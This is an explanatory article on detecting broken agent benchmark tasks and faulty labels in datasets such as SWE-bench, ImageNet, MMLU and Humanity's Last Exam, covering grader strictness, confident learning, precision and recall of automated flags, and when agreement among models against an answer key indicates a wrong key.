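# Finding broken agent tasks with run statistics and automated transcript review

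## What is a broken agent task, and what does triage add to reading every task?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things like read files, run commands, edit code or click through web pages. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks that software can grade. The score is usually the percentage of tasks an agent passes, and people use it to choose products or judge whether a model has acquired a dangerous skill. Some tasks are broken, either because they have no solution as written or because they pass work that is wrong. Finding these tasks by hand is slow, so in 2025 and 2026 several groups developed faster methods that use patterns in which agents pass or fail each task, and language models that read task files and records of agents' work.

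### One task, from issue text to verdict

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of programming tasks, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss shared code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each change, and kept only the changes where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

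One of these tasks concerns sympy, a library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The agent receives this report (the issue text) and a copy of the project's codebase (the repository) from before the fix, and has to edit the code so that the crash goes away. The benchmark's software then applies the edits and runs tests that the agent never saw. One of them calls `kernS` on the same expression and compares the result with the correct fraction. Tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code are labeled FAIL_TO_PASS. The benchmark also runs PASS_TO_PASS tests, which passed before the fix and should still pass after it, to catch edits that fix one bug but introduce another. The project's own fix serves as the reference solution, which coding benchmarks call the gold patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024)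 presents this task as sound because the report makes the bug easy to reproduce and the test covers exactly that bug.

The agent passes only if every test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial fix counts the same as no valid fix. One unfair test among a hundred fair ones is therefore enough to fail good work.

A task is one benchmark item, made up of an instruction, an environment to work in, and a grader that decides pass or fail. The grader in SWE-bench is a set of tests; elsewhere it may be a script that inspects a database, or a language model with a marking guide. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The transcript is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls, outputs and the grader's log. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome,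 which is the state the agent leaves the environment in. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Because a model's output varies between attempts, evaluators usually run each task several times. An agent's pass rate on a task is the share of its runs that pass.

### Strict graders and lenient graders

A broken task is one whose verdict does not track whether the agent did the work. The error can run in either direction.

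A strict grader rejects correct solutions. In OpenAI's example, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asked whether he was missing something. The hidden test passes only if the function warns that the setting is deprecated, in the exact wording the developers chose while discussing their own fix. Neither the warning nor its wording appears in the issue text. An agent that reasonably responded to the complaint by making the setting work would fail.

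A lenient grader accepts wrong or incomplete work. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns only empty replies on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It passed 38% of them, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. In some of the tasks, the customer requests something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted an empty reply as a correct refusal.

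SWE-bench has errors in this direction too. In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), three researchers took 251 patches that had passed every test, compared them with the projects' own fixes, and judged 32 incorrect and 37 incomplete. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that a larger share of passing patches, 29.6% on average, behaved differently from the project's own fix when run on extra tests written with the help of a language model. These differences are not necessarily errors, since two good fixes can behave differently where the issue text doesn't specify the behaviour.

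### Four places where a defect can sit

*BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts defects by the part of the task at fault: the instruction, the environment, the grader or the reference solution. An invented example can illustrate all four. An agent receives a file of a shop's orders and an instruction to write a program that prints total sales for each month. Hidden tests run the program and compare its output with stored totals.

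Suppose first that the fault is in the instruction. The file marks some orders as refunded, and the stored totals exclude them, but the instruction never mentions refunds. A program that adds up every order follows the instruction but fails.

A fault in the environment can break a task. For example, the instruction might tell the agent to fetch exchange rates from a web address, but the agent's sandboxed computer has no network connection or the website has moved.

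A faulty grader may be too strict, for example if it compares output character by character and rejects 1200.0 because the stored text has 1200.00. It may also be too lenient. If its tests checked only January, a program that got every other month wrong would pass.

The reference solution is wrong if its author read 03/04 as 3 April where the shop meant 4 March. The stored totals come from that solution, so every correct program then fails. Rerunning the reference solution is an easy mechanical check that exposes many environment faults, but it misses this error because the solution reproduces its own wrong totals.

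Real defects are harder to classify, because most are mismatches between two parts. The refund case could be classed as an instruction that leaves something out or as a grader that tests for something nobody asked for. When a defect could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, Tu and colleagues assign it to the instruction, reasoning that reference programs usually derive from working code, while instructions leave assumptions unwritten. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, use only three categories and count a wrong reference answer as a grading fault. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, group defects by the repair they need. They therefore have a separate class, task drift, for tasks that broke after release because a software package, public service or web page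 changed. Two audits may therefore report different shares of "instruction defects" even if they found much the same problems.

### Why careful reading is expensive and still leaves defects

The issue text of a SWE-bench task averages only 195 words, but a reviewer has to understand the surrounding code to judge whether the hidden tests are fair. Jimenez and colleagues put the average repository at about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, with about 120 tests per task. To screen 1,699 of these tasks in 2024, OpenAI engaged 93 Python developers, trained them on 50 examples that its own engineers had already labelled, and had three of them label each task separately, for a total of more than 5,000 reviews. Smaller collections also take a lot of work. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes 14 reviewers working through an initial screen, a selection panel, and a further examination of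 each of the 100 remaining tasks by at least two senior reviewers, for a final set of 82.

Reading transcripts as well as tasks multiplies the work, because each task has one transcript per run. Anthropic advises reading transcripts regularly, but lists reviewer fatigue and patchy coverage among the drawbacks of doing it by hand. Wang and colleagues audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Three human labels for each task would have required about 100,000 reviews, not counting transcripts.

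Even with the money and time to read every task, reviewers would miss some faults, because the people best qualified to check a task often have trouble seeing what it leaves out. Tu and colleagues attribute this to two effects from psychology. The curse of knowledge makes it hard for someone who knows a fact to imagine a reader who doesn't, and solution fixation keeps someone who has worked out one answer from seeing others. In one task from BIXBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis, the instruction asks for all genes whose activity differs significantly between groups, but the reference program first discards two samples that the instruction never mentions. Experts who reviewed the task again left this unchanged, while all five language models that Tu and colleagues used as auditors flagged it. Generalist reviewers don't solve the problem, as Wang and colleagues point out, because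 they lack the knowledge to say whether a specialist's unstated step is standard practice or a trap.

Other defects appear only after the review. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out at a computer's command line, went through human review, model-assisted auditing and deliberate attempts to cheat its graders before release. Buchanan and colleagues still found 28 tasks in need of repair, including 12 affected by drift that began afterwards. Screened programming sets have also turned out to contain broken tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports many unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that passed OpenAI's 2024 screening. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, are broken.

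### Triage, precision and recall

Triage means ranking or flagging tasks so that reviewers spend their limited time on the ones most likely to be broken. A flag is an automated, unconfirmed signal that a task may be broken. Precision and recall measure how good the flags are. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are actually broken, and recall is the share of broken tasks that get flagged.

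Take a benchmark of 100 tasks of which 20 are broken, and an automated check that flags 30 tasks, 15 of them rightly.

| | Broken | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is 15/30, or 50%, and recall is 15/20, or 75%. Half the flags are false alarms, but the 30 flagged tasks contain 15 broken ones, while 30 tasks picked at random would contain about 6. Reviewers miss the 5 broken tasks among the 70 they don't open. A looser check would catch more of those but raise more false alarms. At the extreme, it would flag all 100 tasks, with 100% recall and 20% precision, and reviewers would have to read every task.

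The right balance between missed defects and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Tu and colleagues put recall first, arguing that a missed defect can distort a leaderboard, whereas an expert can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds. That estimate is believable when the flag points to one line of code that discards two samples, but much less so when the dispute is whether a hidden test in a very large repository is fair. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each task on that question.

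Measured values are close to the invented ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the automated review that Buchanan and colleagues built reached 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall against the list of tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired. This corresponds to 35 flagged tasks, 20 of them correct, and 8 repaired tasks missed. But the review had helped to produce that list, so these figures measure agreement with the outcome more than an independent ability to find defects. A cleaner test needs people to read the unflagged tasks too. The Harbor-Index team did this for 34 tasks from a draft of its collection. The automated review had flagged 14, and human readers confirmed 12 of those. The defects it missed included a wrong reference answer and a question with two defensible answers.

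Published precision figures also differ in what they count. Tu and colleagues calculate theirs over individual findings, and only within tasks already confirmed to have a defect. Their figure excludes false alarms on sound tasks, so it does not show how many flagged tasks are broken.

A flag only changes the order in which people read tasks. People still have to decide whether to remove or repair a task, and a wrong decision does harm, because removing a hard but fair task makes the benchmark easier. OpenAI knowingly accepted that risk in 2024. It discarded a task if any one of three reviewers found a severe problem, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks screened, and it conceded that the filter was probably overzealous. Buchanan and colleagues chose to repair tasks instead, and their software can draft a change but cannot add it to the benchmark. Their experience showed why a person should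 decide. Some of the fixes that users proposed corrected the underlying fault, but others only loosened a text pattern until the reported failure went away.

### Two families of signal

Flags come from two kinds of evidence. The first is run statistics, which require no reading. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark builders to look for outliers in trial runs. If agents keep failing a task that should be easy, the task may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the difficult tasks, there may be a shortcut. Anthropic says that for the strongest current models, a pass rate of zero over many runs is most often a sign of a broken task. Once the runs exist, these statistics take almost no work to compute and cover every task, but a pass rate doesn't show which part of a task is broken.

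The other kind of evidence comes from language models that review the tasks. An auditor model receives a task's files and a list of defect types, and returns suspected defects with the passages that support them. A static audit uses only the files, while a trajectory audit also uses transcripts and the grader's output. Tu and colleagues ran five models over 50 biology tasks in under 12 minutes for less than $15. An auditor model can report a defect that does not exist, and a static audit can miss a fault that appears only when something runs, such as a machine running out of memory halfway through the tests.

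## How were wrong labels found in ImageNet and MMLU?

Researchers were using models to find faulty test items before today's agent benchmarks existed. They developed the method on simpler tests, in which every item has one stored answer, called a label. ImageNet's validation set, which most people use as its test set, has 50,000 photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes such as "school bus" or "zucchini". MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A wrong label in either set causes correct answers to be marked wrong, as an overly strict grader does in an agent benchmark.

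Many of ImageNet's errors come from the way its builders collected labels. According to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), the builders searched the internet for pictures of a class and then asked people whether that class was present. Someone who is shown a bus and asked whether the picture contains a "passenger car" may well answer yes, without knowing that "school bus" is also one of the classes.

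### Confident learning, step by step

Checking 50,000 photographs against 1,000 classes by hand takes a long time. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to find the labels most likely to be wrong, using only the existing labels and a classifier that gives each item a probability for every class.

The probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning that the classifier was not trained on the item whose label is being checked. Otherwise, it might have memorised a wrong label and would repeat it. The usual solution is cross-validation, which splits the data into four parts, trains on three, predicts the fourth, and rotates until every part has predictions.

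Each class j then gets its own threshold, which is the average probability of j over all the items labelled j. A classifier may be much more confident on dogs than on foxes, so a probability of 0.7 is weaker evidence for a dog than for a fox.

The next step is to build a table, called the confident joint, that counts items by given label and likely true label. A class qualifies as an item's likely true label if the item's probability for that class is at or above the class's threshold. If several classes qualify, the most probable one is chosen, and if none does, the item is left out of the table. In an invented example with ten pictures, the threshold is 0.60 for fox and 0.80 for dog.

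| Picture | Given label | Probability of fox | Probability of dog | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fox | 0.95 | 0.05 | fox |
| B | fox | 0.90 | 0.10 | fox |
| C | fox | 0.75 | 0.25 | fox |
| D | fox | 0.35 | 0.65 | none |
| E | fox | 0.05 | 0.95 | dog |
| F | dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | dog |
| G | dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | dog |
| H | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| I | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| J | dog | 0.70 | 0.30 | fox |

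Pictures E and J look mislabelled. A rule that flagged every disagreement between classifier and label would flag D as well, but 0.65 is low for a dog by this classifier's standards, so D doesn't count either way. The confident joint is therefore:

| | Likely fox | Likely dog |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fox | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled dog | 1 | 4 |

Because D is missing, the fox row adds up to four pictures instead of five, so the method scales its counts up to 3.75 and 1.25. The two cells where label and likely class differ then hold 1.25 + 1 = 2.25 pictures out of 10, an estimated error rate of 22.5%. Next, the method ranks all ten pictures by margin, the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. E has a margin of −0.90, J of −0.40 and D of −0.30. The estimate is about two errors, so E and J go to human reviewers.

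Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. The main conditions are that the classifier's errors are too small to push a probability across its threshold, and that labelling mistakes depend only on the true class. The second condition allows for people confusing leopards with jaguars and not with bathtubs, but it ignores that some photographs of leopards are much harder to recognise than others.

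The method can also reveal problems in the list of classes. It estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile". ImageNet has separate classes called "missile" and "projectile, missile", so even careful labellers could not have told the two apart.

### Checking the flags in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran confident learning on ten widely used datasets (six image, three text and one audio). They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to check the labels it flagged. Each worker saw an item, its given label, the label the classifier predicted instead and typical examples of both classes, then chose the given label, the predicted one, both or neither. Five workers judged each item independently, and the given label counted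 as wrong if fewer than three supported it.

Workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average across the datasets, including 2,916 of 5,440 in ImageNet. The rate was much lower for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits (15 of 100), and much higher for AudioSet, a set of sound clips (275 of 307). For the two largest datasets, workers checked only a random sample. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong.

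Finding a faulty label did not always reveal the correct one. Of the 2,916 faulty ImageNet labels, workers agreed on the classifier's alternative for 1,428. They thought both labels applied for 597 and neither for 293, and they reached no majority on the remaining 598. Some corrections were wrong even when all five workers agreed. The classifier also flagged some correct labels, such as "sewing machine" for a close crop of an old sewing machine and "airplane" for a runway seen from inside a cockpit. Workers upheld both.

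Crowd workers were also an imperfect check, and people did not always doubt the labels that a classifier flagged. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, crowd workers confirmed only 54 of 275 flagged labels as errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that the errors confident learning finds in CIFAR-10 don't match the ones people recognise.

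### Three out of four errors had no flag

Until then, people had reviewed only flagged items, so Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures to estimate what the method had missed. They took one flagged and one unflagged picture from each class where possible. The experts spent 67 seconds on each picture, against 5 for the crowd workers, and looked up classes they didn't know. At least two experts judged each picture, and the whole group settled any disagreements.

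Experts found a faulty label on 41.4% of the flagged pictures and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Flagged pictures were 2.6 times as likely to have a faulty label, so the flags are useful to anyone with a limited budget. But only 11% of the pictures had a flag. Applying the experts' rates to the whole set gives about 2,250 faulty labels among the flagged pictures and 7,130 among the rest, so the flags caught roughly 24% of the faulty labels. Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to nearly 20%.

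Most of the missed errors were mild. Of the unflagged pictures, 9.1% had a correct label but also showed another class. Only 3.2% had a clearly wrong label where the classifier's alternative was right, compared with 17.7% of the flagged pictures. For these clear errors, the same calculation gives a recall of about 40%.

### Did the errors change which model came out ahead?

Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 trained models on ImageNet before and after removing the label errors, and the ranking stayed largely the same. It changed a lot only on the subset of pictures whose labels the workers had corrected. On that subset, NASNet fell from first place by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last place to first.

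Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the labelling mistakes. To see when this would affect model rankings, they simulated test sets with more label errors by removing correctly labelled pictures at random. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once pictures with corrected labels made up about 9% of the test set, compared with 2.9% in the original.

The subset probably exaggerates the effect, though. The ImageNet flags came from the predictions of a ResNet-50 classifier, which also supplied the corrected labels. A picture could enter the subset only if workers preferred ResNet-50's label to the old one, which favors ResNet-50 (20th by the old labels, 2nd by the new) and perhaps similar models. Using agents to find broken tasks and then ranking the same agents on the repaired benchmark creates the same problem.

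### Relabelling ImageNet with models as proposers

Beyer and colleagues instead used models to propose labels for people to judge, because they wanted a complete new set of labels, with more than one per picture where needed. They began with 19 image models and had five computer-vision experts label 256 pictures as a reference. Six of the models were enough, since their proposals included 97.1% of the labels the experts had chosen. Only 28.3% of the proposals were correct, which was acceptable because people would reject the rest.

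If all the models agreed with the old label, the team kept it without showing the picture to anyone. This left 24,889 of the 50,000 pictures for people to review. Five people judged every proposed label on each of those pictures, and a statistical model combined their answers, giving less weight to raters who made more mistakes. The process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The team dropped the other 3,163 pictures because they had no labels left.

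Progress looked smaller on the new labels. A one-point gain on the old labels corresponded to a gain of about 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. This was partly because strong models had learned patterns in how ImageNet's labels were chosen. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor and a keyboard, so a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time. Two of the strong models matched it 71% of the time.

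That result also shows the risk of leaving half the pictures without human review. The predictions of models trained on ImageNet's labels can match a wrong label because the models learned the same mistake. Six models are a better filter than the single classifier that Northcutt and colleagues used, but Beyer and colleagues didn't report a human check of the pictures they skipped.

A parallel project, *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), also gave people a shortlist of candidate labels for each of 10,000 pictures. By contrast, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes a relabelling of the training set that used only a model's predictions.

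### MMLU: people first, models second

In the best-known audit of MMLU, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts read 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in total. They chose the questions at random, without using model flags. The experts checked whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key listed that option. Where they could, they traced the question to its original source.

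Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, but the rate varied widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors, and about a third of all those sampled had a wrong answer key. In one, the answer marked correct for preventing Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa. Other questions were missing context from their source, such as one in econometrics that begins "Consider again the VAR model of equation 16" but doesn't include the equation. The law questions assume American law without saying so. Such missing context resembles the underspecified instructions in agent tasks, and Gema and colleagues found it especially hard to catch.

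The 6.49% comes from a random sample, so it depends on the experts' judgment but not on which errors a model detects. Three annotators reviewed five of the worst subjects, and their agreement ranged from 0.64 for human sexuality to 0.96 for formal logic, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Removing the faulty questions changed some rankings. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th to 1st, which is plausible when more than half the questions are bad. Other changes are harder to believe, such as GPT-4's score in human sexuality falling from 0.91 to 0.43. Removing faulty questions could only cause that drop if the great majority of the subject's questions were faulty, so something else probably differed between the two evaluations.

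Gema and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the errors. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to mark each question "ok" or "not ok". The best result came from Claude 3 Opus with five Wikipedia paragraphs attached to each question. It caught 83% of the faulty questions, but wrongly flagged so many others that its F2 score, which combines precision and recall with more weight on recall, was only 41.9 out of 100. Gema and colleagues concluded that this was not good enough to produce a clean dataset.

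### What has happened since

The models in these results are several generations old, but the faulty labels have outlasted them. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that most researchers still use ImageNet's 2012 labels, even after a series of corrections. Gema and colleagues found that some of MMLU's errors persisted in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor.

Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set again, using seven trained annotators who could see model predictions. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the pictures needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from ImageNet's list of classes. Northcutt and colleagues' earlier estimate of nearly 20% wrong labels was higher largely because they also counted labels that were right but incomplete.

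Volkov and colleagues had expected to write the guidelines once, but new edge cases, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, forced them to revise the definitions throughout. A second pass over the pictures was still under way when they published. In an earlier case study on difficult pictures, trained annotators reviewed the cases where GPT-4o disagreed with them, and about half the time they accepted its answer or added it to their own. Volkov and colleagues conclude that a language model now labels better than untrained crowd workers, and that trained people working with a model do better than either alone.

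The main audits differed in who chose the items and who decided:

| Audit | Items that people read | Role of models | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 of 50,000 ImageNet pictures | Proposed labels; agreement with the old label excused a picture from review | Five raters per picture |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Flagged items in ten datasets, plus 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures | Chose the flagged items | Five crowd workers per item; experts for a sample |
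| Gema and colleagues | 5,700 random MMLU questions | None in the audit | 14 experts |
| Volkov and colleagues | All 50,000 ImageNet pictures | Offered suggestions | Seven trained annotators |

### What carries over to agent tasks

Broken agent tasks can be found the same way, with automatic flags picking out suspect tasks and human judges checking them. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of unflagged tasks. Without such a sample, Northcutt and colleagues would have underestimated ImageNet's error rate at 6%.

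The confident learning calculation doesn't transfer to agent tasks. It works because thousands of items share the same classes, so a classifier's behaviour on all the images labelled "fox" helps to judge one of them. An agent task has no class and no single label. Its verdict depends on several parts, and Tu and colleagues point out that each can look reasonable on its own. Confident learning also suggests a correction for each image it flags, whereas a failed run shows only that the agent and the grader disagreed. An auditor can't simply compare answers to see whether several agents agree with each other against the key, because two correct programs may share hardly any lines.

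Some defects in agent tasks, such as an environment running out of memory or losing its network connection, have no counterpart in the older tests. Wang and colleagues audited both kinds of benchmark and found almost no environment faults in question-and-answer sets but considerably more in agentic ones.

Evidence about agent tasks also takes much longer to collect. Once a classifier's predictions exist, finding label errors in ImageNet's training set takes three minutes, according to MIT's course notes *Label Errors and Confident Learning*. The classifier also gives a probability for every class on every picture. An agent run can take hours and produces only a pass or fail, so the nearest equivalent of a probability is a pass rate estimated from a handful of runs. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, giving the same pass rate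 as an impossible task.

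## When strong models agree with each other and not with the answer key, is the key wrong?

Confident learning, the method behind the ImageNet audits, uses a classifier's probabilities. Language models answer in words and numbers, so auditors of question-and-answer benchmarks can instead put the same question to several models and flag it if they all give the same answer and it differs from the key. The check relies on different models rarely making the same mistake, but they quite often do. A flag can therefore mean a wrong key, a badly written question or a shared error.

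### Why agreement looks like strong evidence

Suppose three models each answer 80% of a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions correctly. Suppose also that they err independently, and that a model that errs picks one of the nine wrong options at random. All three then err on the same question with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. When they do, the second and third models each have a one-in-nine chance of picking the same wrong option as the first. All three therefore give the same wrong answer on about 0.01% of questions, or one in 10,000.

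Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of the 1,000 questions. All three models find the true answer to about half of these (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 51%), so the auditor flags about 26 wrong keys and almost certainly no correct ones.

Real models' errors are correlated. The models learn from much of the same text, so they can all pick up a mistake that is common on the web, and a question that is easy to misread can mislead all of them. Suppose each of three models still scores 80%, but half of its errors are on the same 10% of questions, which all three get wrong. On those questions, they all pick the same wrong option 40% of the time. If no two models share any of their other errors, all three are right on 60% of questions.

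| | Independent errors | Shared errors | Shared errors, cleaner benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys in 1,000 questions | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Flags on wrong keys | 26 | 30 | 3 |
| Flags on correct keys | 0.1 | 38 | 40 |
| Precision | over 99% | 44% | 7% |

The counts leave out the occasional question where the models and the key are wrong in different ways. In the last column the models are as good as before, but someone has already corrected most of the keys. Few wrong keys are left to find, while the models' shared mistakes remain, so nearly every flag is a false alarm. The signal is most useful on a benchmark that nobody has checked.

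### How often models share a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both miss a question choose the same wrong option. It used answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models, about 14,000 four-option questions) and Hugging Face's (349 models, about 12,000 questions, most with ten options). If models picked among the wrong options at random, they would agree 33% of the time on HELM and 13% on Hugging Face. On average, they agreed 60% and 42% of the time.

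Choosing models from different companies reduces their agreement only a little. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared architecture (the basic design of the network) added about 8. Pairs with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time. Two HELM models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

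Agreement also rose with accuracy, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. That is a problem for auditors, who would naturally pick the strongest models. But part of the effect may come from the wrong keys that auditors are looking for. When two models both give the true answer to a question whose key is wrong, the leaderboard records two identical errors. Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the source of HELM's questions, contain errors. Faulty questions could make up much of what a model scoring 90% misses, but only a small part of what a model scoring 50% misses. The 60% figure therefore probably overstates how often models share real mistakes, especially for strong models.

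Agreement among a whole group of models is much rarer than agreement between two. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on MMLU-Pro, MMLU's ten-option successor, and found 160 questions that all of them missed. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. If the models had chosen at random, only about 23% would have picked the most popular wrong option. A person would have to read only those seven of the more than 12,000 questions to know whether the models or the key was wrong.

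Flagging a question whenever the models' majority answer differs from the key is a much looser rule than requiring every model to contradict the key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models matched the key on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, so the majority rule would have flagged 15.7% of the benchmark. At least one model matched the key on 98.4% of questions, so the unanimous rule would have flagged at most 1.6%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one option was attractive but wrong.

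### Reading every question that a model missed

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used disagreement with the answer key to choose which questions to review by hand. They took 15 older benchmarks that researchers had largely stopped using because models scored so well on them, to find out whether the remaining errors came from the models or the tests. They gave each question to several of the strongest models and reviewed every question that at least one model got wrong, correcting wrong keys and removing badly written questions. They called the results platinum benchmarks, meaning tests on which a perfect score is attainable.

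The rule does not require consensus because Vendrow and colleagues were looking for two kinds of fault. They expected models to disagree with a wrong key, but to disagree with each other when a question was ambiguous or contradictory. In one grade-school maths problem, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and the farmer then divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The problem has no correct answer for the models to agree on.

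The inspection found 310 badly written questions and 26 wrong keys among 3,062 questions, excluding one benchmark of questions about pictures that needed new labels throughout. Badly written questions were about twelve times as common as wrong keys. Most of them (193) came from three reading-comprehension sets, where a question often had more acceptable answers than the key listed, but the ratio was similar outside those sets. So when strong models reject a key, the question may well be at fault, in which case replacing the key with the models' answer would be the wrong fix.

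How often a model's error came from a faulty question or answer key depended heavily on the benchmark. These faults caused about 90% of the average model's errors on the simplest arithmetic sets, 77% on SVAMP (short maths word problems) and 48% on GSM8K (longer ones), but only 5% on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions and 10% on a set of pronoun puzzles. The percentages count errors, so a broken question that every model missed counts many times, while a sound question that only one weak model missed counts once. The share of inspected questions that were faulty was therefore probably lower.

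Human experts also make mistakes. One hundred of the mathematics questions were also among the corrected MMLU questions that Gema and colleagues had published. The two sets of corrections differed on one question. According to Vendrow and colleagues, a human expert had accidentally replaced the right answer to that question with a wrong one.

### Disagreements that come from the grader

With multiple-choice questions, a program can compare a model's answer with the key exactly. In harder mathematics, the same answer can be written in many forms, and the program makes mistakes when comparing them.

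Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) audited Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems, in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. A mathematician looked for faulty problem statements by reading every problem twice, not by using model disagreement. The mathematician checked that each problem gave the information needed to solve it and that a grader could verify the result against a stored answer. The team edited 647 problems and tagged 247 that don't suit automatic grading, such as requests for a proof or questions about a missing picture. They did not systematically check the stored answers.

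Disagreements between graders also exposed some wrong answers. Ballon and colleagues had two language models grade the same solutions by GPT-5, and the graders disagreed on 338 of them. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that 11 came from wrong or incomplete stored answers and three from badly posed problems. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The stored answer lists only four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5's more general formula includes this pair.

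The mathematician who read every problem twice missed the three badly posed ones, because their ambiguity became clear only when someone tried to solve them. This is a good reason to have models attempt every problem, even if people make all the decisions.

Nearly all the other disagreements were errors by the weaker grader, Omni-Judge, usually because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equivalent. An auditor who treated every rejected answer as evidence against the key would have spent most of their time on grading errors. The 14% is also not a general rate of wrong keys, because the sample includes only disagreements between graders, and a wrong key would often make both graders reject a correct answer.

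### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions across many academic fields. As extra evidence, several strong models attempted each question up to eight times, and a program compared their answers with the key. Consistent failure by strong models could prompt the experts to look at a question again, but Zhai and colleagues did not accept agreement among models as proof that an answer was right. They do not report separately how many errors the models' attempts revealed.

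The experts kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, so not every revised question had a wrong key. On the questions whose wording or answer the experts changed, GPT-5.2 scored 14% before revision and 52% after, and the six other models with published scores rose by at least 30 points.

That rise suggests that the models had often been right when they disagreed with the answer key. But part of it may be circular, because the model that drafted repairs could see earlier models' answers, and experts considered its drafts alongside their own. The experts had the final decision, but some keys may still have moved towards the answers models tend to give.

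Even after the repairs, no model got much more than half of these questions right. A rule that flags a question only when several models reach the correct answer would therefore have missed about half of the faults, and probably more. Flags would also be hard to confirm in some subjects. Among the questions that had not passed the first check, the experts marked about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain, so even if the models all agreed, a reviewer might be unable to tell whether the key was wrong.

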